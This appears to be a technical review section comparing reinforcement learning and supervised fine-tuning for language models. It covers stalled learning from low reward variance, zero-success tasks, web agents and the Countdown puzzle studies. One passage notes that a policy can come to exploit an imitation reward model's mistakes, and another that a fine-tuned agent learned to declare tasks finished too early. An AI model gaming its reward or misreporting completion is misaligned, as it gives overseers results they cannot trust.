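The reward spread is likely to be small when a task calls for text unlike what the base model would write after the prompt. Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They used GPT-2 for dialogue and film reviews and T5-base for the other five datasets. They ran RL using PPO, and SFT using reference answers. On six datasets, the reward measured how closely an answer matched reference text. On the film reviews, a classifier scored how positive the continuation was.

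Two changes to the benchmark's setup were meant to make the comparison fairer. The benchmark's SFT model for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about passages of text, had also trained on other question-answering datasets, so a new one was trained on NarrativeQA alone. For the film reviews, RL used the same positive reviews as SFT, instead of the whole training set that the benchmark had given it.

For each of 5,000 training prompts per dataset, they estimated the average and standard deviation of the reward from ten sampled answers. NarrativeQA and ToTTo, which asks for a one-sentence description of a table, contained many prompts with a low average reward and almost no spread. CommonGen also had a noticeable number. They read the outputs and found that the base model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, and these continuations all earned roughly the same low score.

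They then correlated each prompt's initial reward standard deviation with the absolute change in its average reward after training. The table shows these correlations next to the average rewards on the training prompts:

| Dataset | Task | Base model | After RL | After SFT | Correlation, RL | Correlation, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | answer questions about a passage | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
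| ToTTo | describe a table | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| CommonGen | write a sentence from given words | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | summarise news | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| IWSLT 2017 | translate | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DailyDialog | continue a conversation | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IMDB | continue a film review | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

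On NarrativeQA and ToTTo, RL mostly changed the rewards of prompts whose sampled answers varied in reward before fine-tuning, while SFT changed the rewards of the other prompts almost as much. On IMDB, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and its change in reward is the same for RL and SFT, because most prompts with little spread already had a high reward, leaving little for either method to change.

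The correlations count both increases and decreases in reward, so they don't show whether training improved the rewards. On NarrativeQA, the average reward did not rise under RL, so the correlation of 0.48 means only that RL changed the rewards of some prompts more than others. CommonGen has the lowest correlation for RL, even though it is one of the three datasets with the most stalled prompts.

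Comparing datasets gives more direct evidence of the harm. For each dataset, Razin and colleagues took the 10th percentile of the prompts' initial reward standard deviations, leaving out prompts with an average reward above 0.9. The lower this percentile was, the worse RL did relative to SFT. The trend also appeared at the 1st, 5th and 15th percentiles and with NLPO, a version of PPO adapted to text. But the comparison covers only seven datasets, which also differ in task and reward.

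SFT had another advantage on most of these tasks because it trained on the kind of reference text that the reward compared answers with. RL still reached a higher training reward than SFT on translation, dialogue and film reviews, where the base model's answers already differed in reward. On unseen translation prompts, however, SFT scored 0.337, while RL scored 0.299, slightly below the base model's 0.307.

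### The same failure with exact gradients

Poor exploration could also explain the benchmark results. A language model can write an enormous number of different answers, so a batch of samples may give a bad estimate of the expected gradient even when that gradient is large. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with at most ten possible labels, where they could look up the reward of every label and compute the expected gradient exactly.

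They used a small fully connected network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the image network ResNet18 on the photographs of CIFAR10, and BERT-mini, a small language model, on STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are. They first trained each network to assign roughly equal probability to several labels per example, five on the image datasets and three on STS-B. For fine-tuning, they picked one label per example as the right one and gave it a reward of 1, while every other label got −1. For 90% of the examples, the right label was among those from the first stage. For the other 10% it was not, so the network started fine-tuning with nearly all its probability on labels that scored −1.

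RL easily reached a high reward on the 90%, but it could not do so on the other 10% in a reasonable time, even after 5,000 passes through the data. SFT quickly reached the maximum reward on both. On the 10%, RL did even worse with plain gradient descent than with Adam, and changing the learning rate made no noticeable difference.

Another version gave the wrong labels of the stalled examples a reward of 0.5, so these examples started with a fairly high average reward. They stalled in much the same way, as the theorem predicts. However, this test doesn't isolate the effect of the higher average, because it also narrows the reward gap between right and wrong answers from 2 to 0.5, which by itself cuts the gradient from those examples to a quarter.

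The problem was slow optimisation, not poor exploration, since RL had access to the reward of every label. In ordinary training with sampled answers, both problems occur together. At $p = 0.001$, the right answer turns up about once in a thousand rollouts, and the gradient averaged over many rollouts approaches the same tiny expected gradient. Under a plain policy gradient, drawing more rollouts reduces the noise in the estimate but doesn't increase the expected gradient.

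The controlled tests leave out generalization between prompts, which could help RL on real tasks. The right labels were random, so nothing a network learned about one example could help it with another. A language model that learns from some prompts to answer a question instead of continuing the text might start doing so on other prompts too. T5-base evidently did not learn enough this way on NarrativeQA, but tests with random labels can't show how often it would happen elsewhere.

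### The gap in training time

Razin and colleagues also proved that RL can be much slower than SFT in a simplified setting. The model is a linear classifier, its training inputs are orthogonal so that it learns about each one independently, and the parameters follow the exact gradient continuously. Suppose the model initially misclassifies an input and gives all the wrong labels equal probability. RL then takes time at least of order $1/\sigma^2$ to make the right label the most likely one, where $\sigma$ is the initial reward standard deviation. SFT takes time at most of order $\ln(1/\sigma)$.

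The one-logit example follows the same pattern, and its training times have exact formulas. Under RL the logit $z$ moves at speed $p(1-p)$, and under SFT at speed $1-p$. Integrating from a starting probability $p_0$ up to one half gives

$$T_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

$$T_{\text{SFT}} = \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} + 1 - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

When $p_0$ is small, the first is close to $1/p_0$, which is about $1/\sigma^2$, while the second grows only with the logarithm of $1/p_0$. At $p_0 = 0.001$, the first is 1,013 units of time and the second is 7.9.

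GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows this gap. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the plain policy gradient maximises the success probability $p$, whereas GRPO maximises something close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is much steeper near zero. In the one-logit example with very large groups, the GRPO gradient is $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$, and the training time is of order $1/\sigma$:

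| Starting probability | Plain RL | GRPO with very large groups | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 19.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | 7.9 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,027 | 2,000 | 14.8 |

The GRPO column gives an upper limit on what the division can achieve. At $p = 0.001$, the average gradient is about 0.004 with groups of 16 and 0.008 with groups of 64. It approaches 0.032 only when groups are so large that nearly all of them contain several successes. Extra rollouts therefore increase the expected gradient under GRPO, unlike under the plain policy gradient, but at a probability of one in a million no practical group would be large enough to approach the limit.

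Dividing by the group's average reward, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* does, gives rare successes still more weight. The practical effect is less clear. *ANCORA* (2026), a study of models that generate their own training problems, adopted the same division for its mathematical properties. Its early runs, which were not a controlled comparison, showed no large or consistent difference in final performance between this division and GRPO's.

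### Attempted repairs

Razin and colleagues tried three common remedies for slow RL on NarrativeQA, with three settings of each. They raised the learning rate. They raised the temperature, which flattens the policy's distribution over tokens. They also added an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more widely. The table gives the setting of each remedy that reached the highest training reward:

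| Training on NarrativeQA | Training reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|
| RL with default settings | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| RL, learning rate 100 times higher | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| RL, temperature 1.5 instead of 1 | 0.077 | 0.118 |
| RL, entropy bonus with coefficient 0.01 | 0.080 | 0.113 |
| SFT alone | 0.493 | 0.537 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.537 | 0.544 |

None of the remedies beat the default settings on the training reward. A higher learning rate doesn't increase the stalled prompts' small share of each update. A higher temperature and the entropy bonus make unusual answers more likely, but nearly all the unusual answers a model can produce are as bad as its usual ones. The results on ToTTo and CommonGen were similar, and on ToTTo the two highest learning rates drove the reward to zero.

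Running SFT before RL raised the test reward from 0.116 to 0.544, but SFT alone reached 0.537, so RL added only 0.007 on the test questions. On the ToTTo validation set, SFT followed by RL scored 0.439, compared with 0.443 for SFT alone. RL helped more on the training prompts, where it added about 0.04 to the reward on each of the three datasets.

Runs with a much smaller supervised phase provide better evidence that SFT made RL more effective. With 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the optimisation steps, SFT followed by RL reached a training reward of about 0.52, which is 96% of the 0.537 reached by the full supervised phase followed by RL. The improvement over RL alone was about 95% as large as with the full supervised phase.

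Before RL, the model's average reward was noticeably lower after the small supervised phase than after the full one. RL then closed almost the entire gap, so it accounted for much of the improvement in this case. The small phase had also greatly reduced the number of prompts with almost no reward spread, which fits the explanation that SFT helped by giving RL something to reinforce. A simpler explanation is that a few examples may have been enough to show the model what kind of answer the task called for. The two are hard to separate because a model that starts attempting the task will also start to get different scores for its answers.

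### Reward variance in later models

GPT-2 and T5-base are tiny compared with current language models, and a current model would normally answer a question about a passage instead of continuing the passage. The failure on NarrativeQA is therefore mainly of historical interest, but the same mechanism affects newer models.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to reward models, the networks that developers train on human preferences to score answers. They proved that when the reward variance $\sigma^2$ is low, the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly, so training is slow. Raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of order $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the initial variance averaged over the training prompts. This bound is much weaker than the $1/\sigma^2$ of the linear setting, but it holds for language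 models in general, as long as training follows the exact gradient.

In theory, natural policy gradient avoids the problem by correcting for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's distribution. In the one-logit example, it divides the gradient $p(1-p)$ by $p(1-p)$, so the logit moves at a constant speed and takes 6.9 units of time to go from $p = 0.001$ to one half. But Razin and colleagues point out that the method requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, which is impractical for a language model.

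In the 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues took a Pythia-2.8B model that had already gone through SFT and trained it with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. They used an existing high-quality reward model as the true reward, in place of human judgement, and trained five weaker reward models to imitate it. Finally, they tested a copy of the true reward that ranked all answers identically but compressed the differences between their scores.

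| Reward used for training | Variance for the initial policy | Accuracy in ranking the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five imitation models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 0.587 to 0.660 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1 |
| Compressed copy of the true reward | 0.111 | 1 |

After one pass through the training prompts, a reward's variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the increase in that reward and 0.834 with the increase in the true reward. The compressed copy ranked every pair of answers correctly, yet training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imitation models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, that advantage can disappear because the policy starts to exploit the imitation model's mistakes.

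These correlations come from only six rewards: the five imitation models and the compressed copy, which Razin and colleagues built to have low variance. The effect also depends on the algorithm. RLOO keeps the size of score differences, whereas GRPO divides it out for each prompt, so uniform compression should matter much less under GRPO. The experiments compare rewards with one another under RL and don't test whether SFT would have done better.

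High reward variance does not guarantee improvement either. In a second set of runs, Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several Pythia and Llama models of up to 3 billion parameters. One reward model produced the highest variance with every language model and the largest increase in its own score, but it was so inaccurate that the true reward did not increase correspondingly. The best reward model also differed between language models, because the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to give.

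Two other papers base methods on the relation between variance and learning. *MMR1* (2025), which trains models that read images as well as text, proves a converse for the simplest policy gradient algorithm: the expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This is a reason to sample high-variance prompts more often. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the scores themselves so that they vary more under the initial policy. This can speed up learning where the scores already reflect real differences in quality, but if a reward model gives two answers the same score, adjusting the scores can't show which answer is better.

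When the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, all sampled answers to a prompt can score the same in practice. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 competition mathematics problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, was either right on all 512 attempts or wrong on all 512. In training on these problems, the KL penalty dominated the updates, as expected when the advantages are zero.

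Much larger models have such prompts too. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes GRPO-based training of a model with on the order of a hundred billion parameters. Changing the number of rollouts per prompt to widen the search reduced the rate of zero-variance prompts by 17%. After this and other improvements, about 5% of the groups still had no variation in reward. These groups include prompts the model had already mastered as well as any it could not solve, so the 5% figure doesn't measure how much the model was failing to learn.

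The share can also grow during training. *COPO* (2025) observes that a model masters the easy problems while still failing on the hard ones, so more and more groups have uniform scores and GRPO's progress slows. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out the prompts on which all rollouts succeed or all fail. This keeps them from diluting the batch, but the model learns nothing from the hard prompts that are filtered out, and *COPO* reports that this filtering discards a large portion of the samples when the model is small.

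The problem is worse on tasks with several necessary steps, because the signal for each step depends on getting the others right. *LongRLVR* (2026) analyses questions about long documents, where a model must select the relevant passages before it can answer. The gradient for selecting one passage contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of selecting it, and the gradient's upper bound also includes the chance that the rest of the selection is good enough for that passage to affect the reward. Suppose an answer earns reward only if the model selects five particular passages, each with an independent probability of 0.1. The gradient for each passage is then $0.09 \times 0.1^4$, or 0.000009, compared with 0.09 if that passage alone were enough. *LongRLVR* proposes a separate reward for selecting the right passages, so that rollouts can score differently even when all their final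 answers are wrong.

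## Tasks where no attempt succeeds

A language model can fail to earn any reward even on a task with only 18 possible answers. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a task, ColorButton. The model presses one of two coloured buttons, then one of three, then one of three again. One of the 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 sequences is the passcode and scores 1, and every other sequence scores 0. The model gets no feedback until after the third press, when it sees only the score.

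### A passcode the model never tries

Before training, the model mostly pressed green-blue-red or red-blue-green. When the passcode was green-blue-red, the model initially succeeded in 60% of attempts, and GRPO with groups of 16 rollouts raised that to 100% within eight updates. When the passcode was red-red-green, no rollout succeeded even with groups of 256, and the success rate was still zero after eight updates.

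The chance of at least one success in a group of $G$ rollouts is $1-(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's probability of pressing the passcode in a single rollout. At $p = 0.0001$, a group of 256 has only a 2.5% chance of containing a success, even though there are only 18 sequences to choose from. If the model had chosen evenly among them, a group of that size would have missed the passcode only about once in two million times.

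GRPO draws every rollout independently from the same policy, so it can't cross off failed attempts as a person guessing a passcode would. One group may contain the same wrong sequence a hundred times. Only the weights carry over from one group to the next, and when every reward in a group is zero, the rewards produce no update. The next group therefore comes from the same distribution.

The two runs differ in both passcode and group size, but the failed run had the larger groups, so group size doesn't explain the failure. Gou and colleagues report no SFT run on ColorButton, but SFT would succeed trivially, as with the six-digit code.

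A model could cross off failed combinations if its prompt included a record of earlier attempts. If it used the record perfectly, it would need at most 18 attempts. Gou and colleagues tried this kind of memory on 749 software-repair tasks. The model attempted each task up to ten times in a row, with its earlier attempts in the prompt. At each point in these records, the researchers showed the model the record and asked for its next step. They then used SFT to teach a copy of the model to make the same decisions without the record.

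| Training | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3% |
| SFT on the recorded attempts | 8.0% |
| PPO | 17.7% |
| SFT on decisions made with the record in view | 51.4% |

PPO used about 505 attempts per task, 9.6 times as many as it took to collect the records. The supervised loss alone doesn't explain the difference, since PPO did better than SFT on the raw attempts, most of which had failed. The model benefited from being able to compare its failures before deciding what to do next. The tasks suited this approach because Gou and colleagues kept only records that ended in an accepted repair after more than one attempt. They also tested the models on the same tasks used for training. On 494 other tasks, the last method raised the success rate only from 4.6% to 8.8%.

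### Four algorithms on a graph search

Several RL algorithms are meant to help when successes are rare. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether these algorithms also help when the model never succeeds. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several branches running outwards from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's edges as pairs of numbers and identifies the central node and the tip of one branch. The model reasons step by step and then writes the path between these two nodes, which scores 1 if every node is right and 0 otherwise.

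The hard version has ten branches with ten nodes each, counting the centre, so the prompt lists 90 edges. The base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved it. A model that could trace a branch without mistakes would be right a tenth of the time by picking one at random, so the base model probably couldn't reliably trace a branch this long.

All four algorithms stayed at zero on the hard graphs:

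| Algorithm | How it works | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | GRPO without the division by the standard deviation | every advantage was zero |
| VinePPO | scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success | the estimate was zero before and after every step |
| Progress Rewards | does the same, but estimates the chance with rollouts from another policy, the prover | the default prover never succeeded either |
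| Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning | rewards the model for at least one success among N answers | it pushed the model away from its failures with no success to push it towards |

VinePPO and Progress Rewards calculate the reward for each step from final outcomes, so Prakash and Buvanesh tried Progress Rewards with two better provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. With these provers, 50% to 60% of the steps had a nonzero advantage, but the policy still never succeeded, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh think the provers were too unlike the policy. A step that raises the prover's chance of success may not help a weaker model that can't finish the path.

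Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning also made the model worse. With N = 8, its formula gives each failed answer a weight between 7 and 8 before clipping, and the model again began to repeat characters. A stronger KL penalty prevented the repetition, but the success rate remained zero. The method failed even on graphs with five branches of five nodes, which Dr. GRPO learned to solve.

These failures might have come from faulty code, since Prakash and Buvanesh had to write some of the algorithms themselves. To check, they ran all four algorithms on graphs with three branches of three nodes each, which the base model solved about 20% of the time before training. All four learned to solve them. At that starting rate, a group of five rollouts, the size used here, contains both a success and a failure 67% of the time. The contrast between the two versions of the task is clear, though the study used only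 one model and one kind of task.

### Easier examples

Dr. GRPO did learn the hard graphs when half of the training prompts were easier ones of the right kind. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed several kinds with the hard graphs in equal proportions:

| Easier graphs in the mix | Hard graphs solved? | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | yes | to search the hard graphs too |
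| Two branches of five nodes | no | often to check only two branches before answering |
| Five branches of two nodes | no | to look up a single edge, without backtracking |
| All three kinds | yes | to solve every kind in the mix |

In the two failed mixtures, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half. The graphs with five branches of five nodes require a model to check more than two branches and to follow a chain of edges. A model gets no reward for checking a third branch when the graph has only two, and it does not need to follow a chain when a branch has only two nodes.

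The better provers, which came from the same kind of training, show how the remedy works. The weaker one had trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes, yet it solved about 65% of the hard graphs. So most of the progress on the hard graphs can come before the model earns any reward on them. The easy prompts supply the gradient, and the habits the model learns from them carry over. Once it solves some of the hard graphs, those prompts supply a gradient too. The random-label tests of Razin and colleagues excluded this kind of transfer by design.

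It is easy to see afterwards why one set of easier graphs helped in this task and another did not, but on most tasks it would be hard to predict which examples will help. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore recommend including every available level of difficulty. Their mixture of all the kinds of graph worked even though two of its three easier components had not helped on their own. The method still needs some prompts that the base model can already solve, so it wouldn't help with an arbitrary passcode, where the model can't learn anything about the answer from an easier version.

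### Whether SFT solves the same graphs

Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately left SFT out, so their study shows that RL fails on this task but not that SFT succeeds. The task comes from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), which reported that ordinary next-token training fails on similar graphs when the model has to write the path directly.

During SFT on bare paths, the model predicts each node with the correct earlier nodes in view. Once the path has entered a branch, the model can find the next node by looking up the edge from the last one. Only the first step out of the centre requires it to work out which branch leads to the destination. The model can therefore learn to predict nearly every training token correctly without learning to search. When it then writes a path by itself, it has to guess the branch, and with ten branches it would be right about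 10% of the time.

On bare paths, both methods probably fail on the graphs, though not equally badly. A 10% success rate would at least give later RL some successes to reinforce, since 41% of groups of five attempts would contain both a success and a failure. It is unclear whether RL could then teach the model to choose the right branch.

SFT on written-out searches would be a different test, because the searches would show the model how to find the branch. The model that learned from the smaller graphs could generate such searches, and SFT on them would probably work, but SFT would then be teaching a method that RL had found.

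### Expert demonstrations for a web agent

The same shortage of successes occurs on more realistic tasks. In *MAG*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks on six websites from screenshots, such as finding a store's most popular search term. The model had up to 25 steps per task and had to write a short instruction for a human user at each step. It earned a reward only if it completed the task. The model chose page elements by numbered marks in one version and by pixel coordinates in the other.

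SFT on demonstrations taught the model the format but not how to do the tasks. With numbered marks, it raised the share of correctly formatted steps from 19% to 98%, but the success rate fell slightly because the model learned to declare tasks finished too early. GRPO starting from this model produced no sustained gain in ten configurations with different rewards, task orders and KL settings. The records of these runs are rough because the training batches being compared contained different tasks, and one apparent gain came from a faulty automatic judge.

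Gan and colleagues then added successful rollouts from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. They ran it twice on each of the 407 training tasks, and it solved 139 of them at least once. For those tasks, each GRPO group contained six rollouts from the policy and up to two of GPT-5.5's successful ones. If all six policy rollouts fail and the group includes two from GPT-5.5, the average reward is 0.25, so GPT-5.5's rollouts get an advantage of +0.75 and the policy's get −0.25.

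| Model | Test success, numbered marks | Test success, coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8.0% | 1.7% |
| After SFT | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| Then 5 rounds of GRPO with demonstrations | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| After 10 rounds | 13.2% | 8.0% |

Tasks with demonstrations came first in training. While they lasted, nearly all of the 41 groups in each round had varied rewards, and afterwards only a few did. This drop is mostly to be expected, because a group that contains an expert success has varied rewards unless the policy also succeeds on every attempt. But it confirms how rarely the policy succeeded by itself.

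The version with coordinates had demonstrations for five rounds and the version with numbered marks had them for three, yet the coordinate version's final gain over SFT was only 0.6 percentage points, well within the noise. Varied rewards were therefore not enough for improvement. With numbered marks, the model solved 23 of 174 test tasks in a single training run, up from 12, a gain of 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 11.5).

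It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from RL. When all the policy's rollouts fail, GRPO raises the probability of only GPT-5.5's answers, so the update resembles SFT on those answers combined with training that makes the policy's own failed answers less likely. The study does not report the natural control, which is SFT on the same GPT-5.5 rollouts. The earlier SFT phase can't serve as that control because it used different demonstrations.

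The gains were mostly on short tasks. The success rate rose from 11.3% to 21.1% on tasks where the reference demonstration had two to five steps, and from 2.3% to 11.4% where it had six to eight. On longer tasks, the trained model still succeeded less than 3% of the time, while GPT-5.5 succeeded 20% to 38% of the time.

### When sampling beats greedy decoding

A second web-agent study shows that RL can also fail to help when successes are plentiful. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) used MiniWoB, a collection of small web pages with tasks such as clicking a menu item or filling in a field. They started from a 4-billion-parameter model that had already had SFT, and measured success with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

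The model began with a greedy success rate of 49.1% on eleven tasks. Gan and colleagues describe these tasks as largely mastered, but the average combines some that the model nearly always solved with others that it often failed. None of 18 GRPO runs produced a credible gain. The best run reached 52.7%, which is two more successes in 55 episodes. When Gan and colleagues repeated that run's configuration with six training seeds, the average was 49.7%.

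Raising the learning rate to $10^{-5}$ lowered the success rate to 33.3%. Raising it to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ lowered the success rate to zero, because the model produced invalid output in 98% of episodes. Adding a KL penalty at that rate kept the model at exactly its starting performance. These drops have a different cause from the stalls on ColorButton and the graphs, where the policy got no task signal.

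Gan and colleagues then measured greedy and sampled success on all 119 MiniWoB tasks and picked ten on which sampling succeeded more often than greedy decoding. On a line-drawing task, for example, greedy decoding never succeeded, but sampling succeeded 58% of the time. The same GRPO recipe raised greedy success on these ten tasks from 20% to 42% in the best of six runs. Five runs gained between 12 and 22 percentage points, and the sixth lost 6.

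Suppose a task has a single choice, and the model gives the right action a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6. Greedy decoding always fails, but 40% of rollouts succeed, and RL only has to raise the probability of the right action above 0.5 for greedy decoding to succeed every time. In the one-logit example, that takes 1.6 units of time, hundreds of times less than starting from a probability of 0.001. If the right action already has a probability of 0.7, greedy decoding already succeeds every time, so RL can make sampled answers more reliable but can't improve the greedy score.

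This limits what we can conclude from the failure on the eleven tasks. Sampled success there was only 32% to 38%, so GRPO had room to make the sampled policy more reliable, and a greedy test would not have detected that improvement. The gain on the ten selected tasks may also be somewhat inflated, because it comes from the best of six runs, and the average over all six was 33%. If Gan and colleagues used the same page layouts to choose the tasks and to score them, the selection also partly explains the low starting score.

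In the study's one direct comparison with SFT, a pilot on five tasks, SFT on expert demonstrations raised success from 50% to 80% (15 to 24 of 30 episodes), while GRPO did not improve success from any starting point. This is weak evidence about the two methods because the pilot had so few episodes and only SFT used the demonstrations.

### Which measurements predicted success

The cases can be compared by what a developer could have measured before starting RL:

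| Task | Sampled success before RL | Greedy success before RL | Result of GRPO on the model's own rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorButton, green-blue-red | 60% | not reported | 100% |
| ColorButton, red-red-green | 0% | not reported | 0% |
| Small graphs | about 20% | not reported | solved |
| Hard graphs alone | 0% | not reported | 0% |
| Six websites, numbered marks | 4.9% | 6.9% | no sustained gain |
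| MiniWoB, eleven tasks | 32% to 38% | 49.1% | no credible gain in greedy success |
| MiniWoB, ten selected tasks | above greedy | 20% | 42% in the best run |

The sampled success rate correctly separated the tasks that stalled at zero from those that RL could learn. But a measured zero is weak evidence when there are few attempts, and even no success in 256 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. RL could learn from that rate in a long run with large groups. An average success rate also doesn't show how unevenly the successes are spread across tasks. On the six websites, the model after SFT solved only 14.4% of the test tasks at least once in six sampled attempts, so most groups of six would have contained no success.

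The practical way to measure reward variance is to compute that share of mixed groups at the group size and temperature planned for training. The share predicts whether GRPO will have a task gradient, but not whether that gradient will improve the result. The runs with pixel coordinates had varied rewards for five rounds but barely improved. On the eleven MiniWoB tasks, the policy sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, but its success rate with greedy decoding did not improve.

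The gap between sampled and greedy success predicted both MiniWoB results, but those results concerned only greedy success. On the websites the gap was negative, and GRPO on the model's own rollouts failed, as predicted. Training with GPT-5.5's demonstrations succeeded despite the negative gap because the successful attempts came from GPT-5.5 rather than the model being trained. The two web-agent studies share a lead author, so they don't independently confirm the rule, and neither tested it on new tasks with a threshold fixed in advance.

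Measuring the gap for each task is also more useful to a developer than measuring the average. On the websites, greedy decoding solved 12 test tasks after SFT, while six sampled attempts solved 25 at least once. Sampling therefore solved at least 13 tasks that greedy decoding failed, even though the average gap was negative.

None of these measurements would have predicted which easier graphs would help with the hard ones. The base model scored zero on the hard graphs whatever the rest of the training set contained, and even the easy graphs that didn't help gave GRPO plenty of reward variance. Training on the easier graphs alone in a trial run, then counting successes on the hard ones, could have shown whether they helped.

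## What a few supervised examples change

A model can earn some reward from the start of RL and still improve little, because it almost never tries the kind of answer that would earn more. For example, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) applied the same RL to two models of the same size, and one ended with about twice the accuracy of the other. SFT on 1,000 examples before RL closed the gap, even when every example ended in a wrong answer.

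### Two models on one number puzzle

The task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models with about 3 billion parameters, using PPO for 250 steps with four rollouts per puzzle. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and correct formatting earned a bonus of 0.1.

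Both models started with similarly low accuracy. At around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%. Llama finished at about 30%.

To explain the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had another language model count four behaviours in the answers: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed each behaviour substantially more often per answer than Llama, on average. As Qwen improved during RL, it checked and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout training. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B generally showed more of these behaviours than the small Llama, but it also rarely backtracked.

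*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) mentions a hypothesis that Qwen's advantage came from its frequent use of words such as "wait" and "verify". The words themselves were probably not essential, since later in training Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

### A plateau despite varied rewards

Llama's difficulty differs from that of the model on the hard graphs, where every rollout failed. Llama's accuracy rose under RL, so some of its rollouts must have earned more reward than others. Even then, a model can miss a better method. Suppose a model either guesses once, which is right 30% of the time, or searches through several combinations, which succeeds 60% of the time. If it searches with probability $q$, its expected reward is $0.3 + 0.3q$, and the RL gradient on the logit that controls searching is $0.3\,q(1-q)$.

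| Initial probability of searching | Reward standard deviation | Chance that four rollouts include a search | RL gradient towards searching | Time for RL to raise the probability to one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.46 | 0.4% | 0.0003 | 3,376 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 59% | 0.048 | 22 |

The reward standard deviation is close to its maximum of 0.5 in both cases, because guesses are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When the model almost never searches, nearly all of that variation comes from lucky and unlucky guesses, and RL can use it only to improve the guessing. A developer who checked only whether rewards varied would miss this problem.

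SFT on examples of searching moves the same logit at speed $1-q$. It takes 5.8 units of time to raise the probability from 0.001 to 0.2. RL then takes another 22 units to raise it to 0.5. Together, the two phases take less than a hundredth of the time RL would take alone.

### Teaching Llama to search

Gandhi and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by giving Llama examples of the behaviours before RL. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, write solutions to Countdown puzzles using only the behaviours they specified. Each dataset had 1,000 training examples, and SFT made five passes through them. Two control datasets had the layout of a reasoned answer but no reasoning. In one, the space for reasoning was empty, and in the other it was filled with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real examples.

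| Examples used for SFT | Llama's accuracy after the same RL |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Solutions with backtracking, checking and the other behaviours | level with Qwen or higher |
| Solutions with the same behaviours, all with wrong answers | the same as with correct answers |
| Empty or placeholder reasoning | about 30% to 35% |

The placeholder control makes it unlikely that Llama only needed longer answers, which give a model more computation before it produces a result. It is also unlikely that Llama improved by learning Claude's solutions, given the wrong answers.

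After SFT on examples of all four behaviours, RL strengthened Llama's backtracking and checking but weakened the other two. When the examples paired backtracking with only one of the weakened behaviours, that behaviour persisted through RL. RL therefore selected among the behaviours in the examples, and which ones survived depended partly on which others were present.

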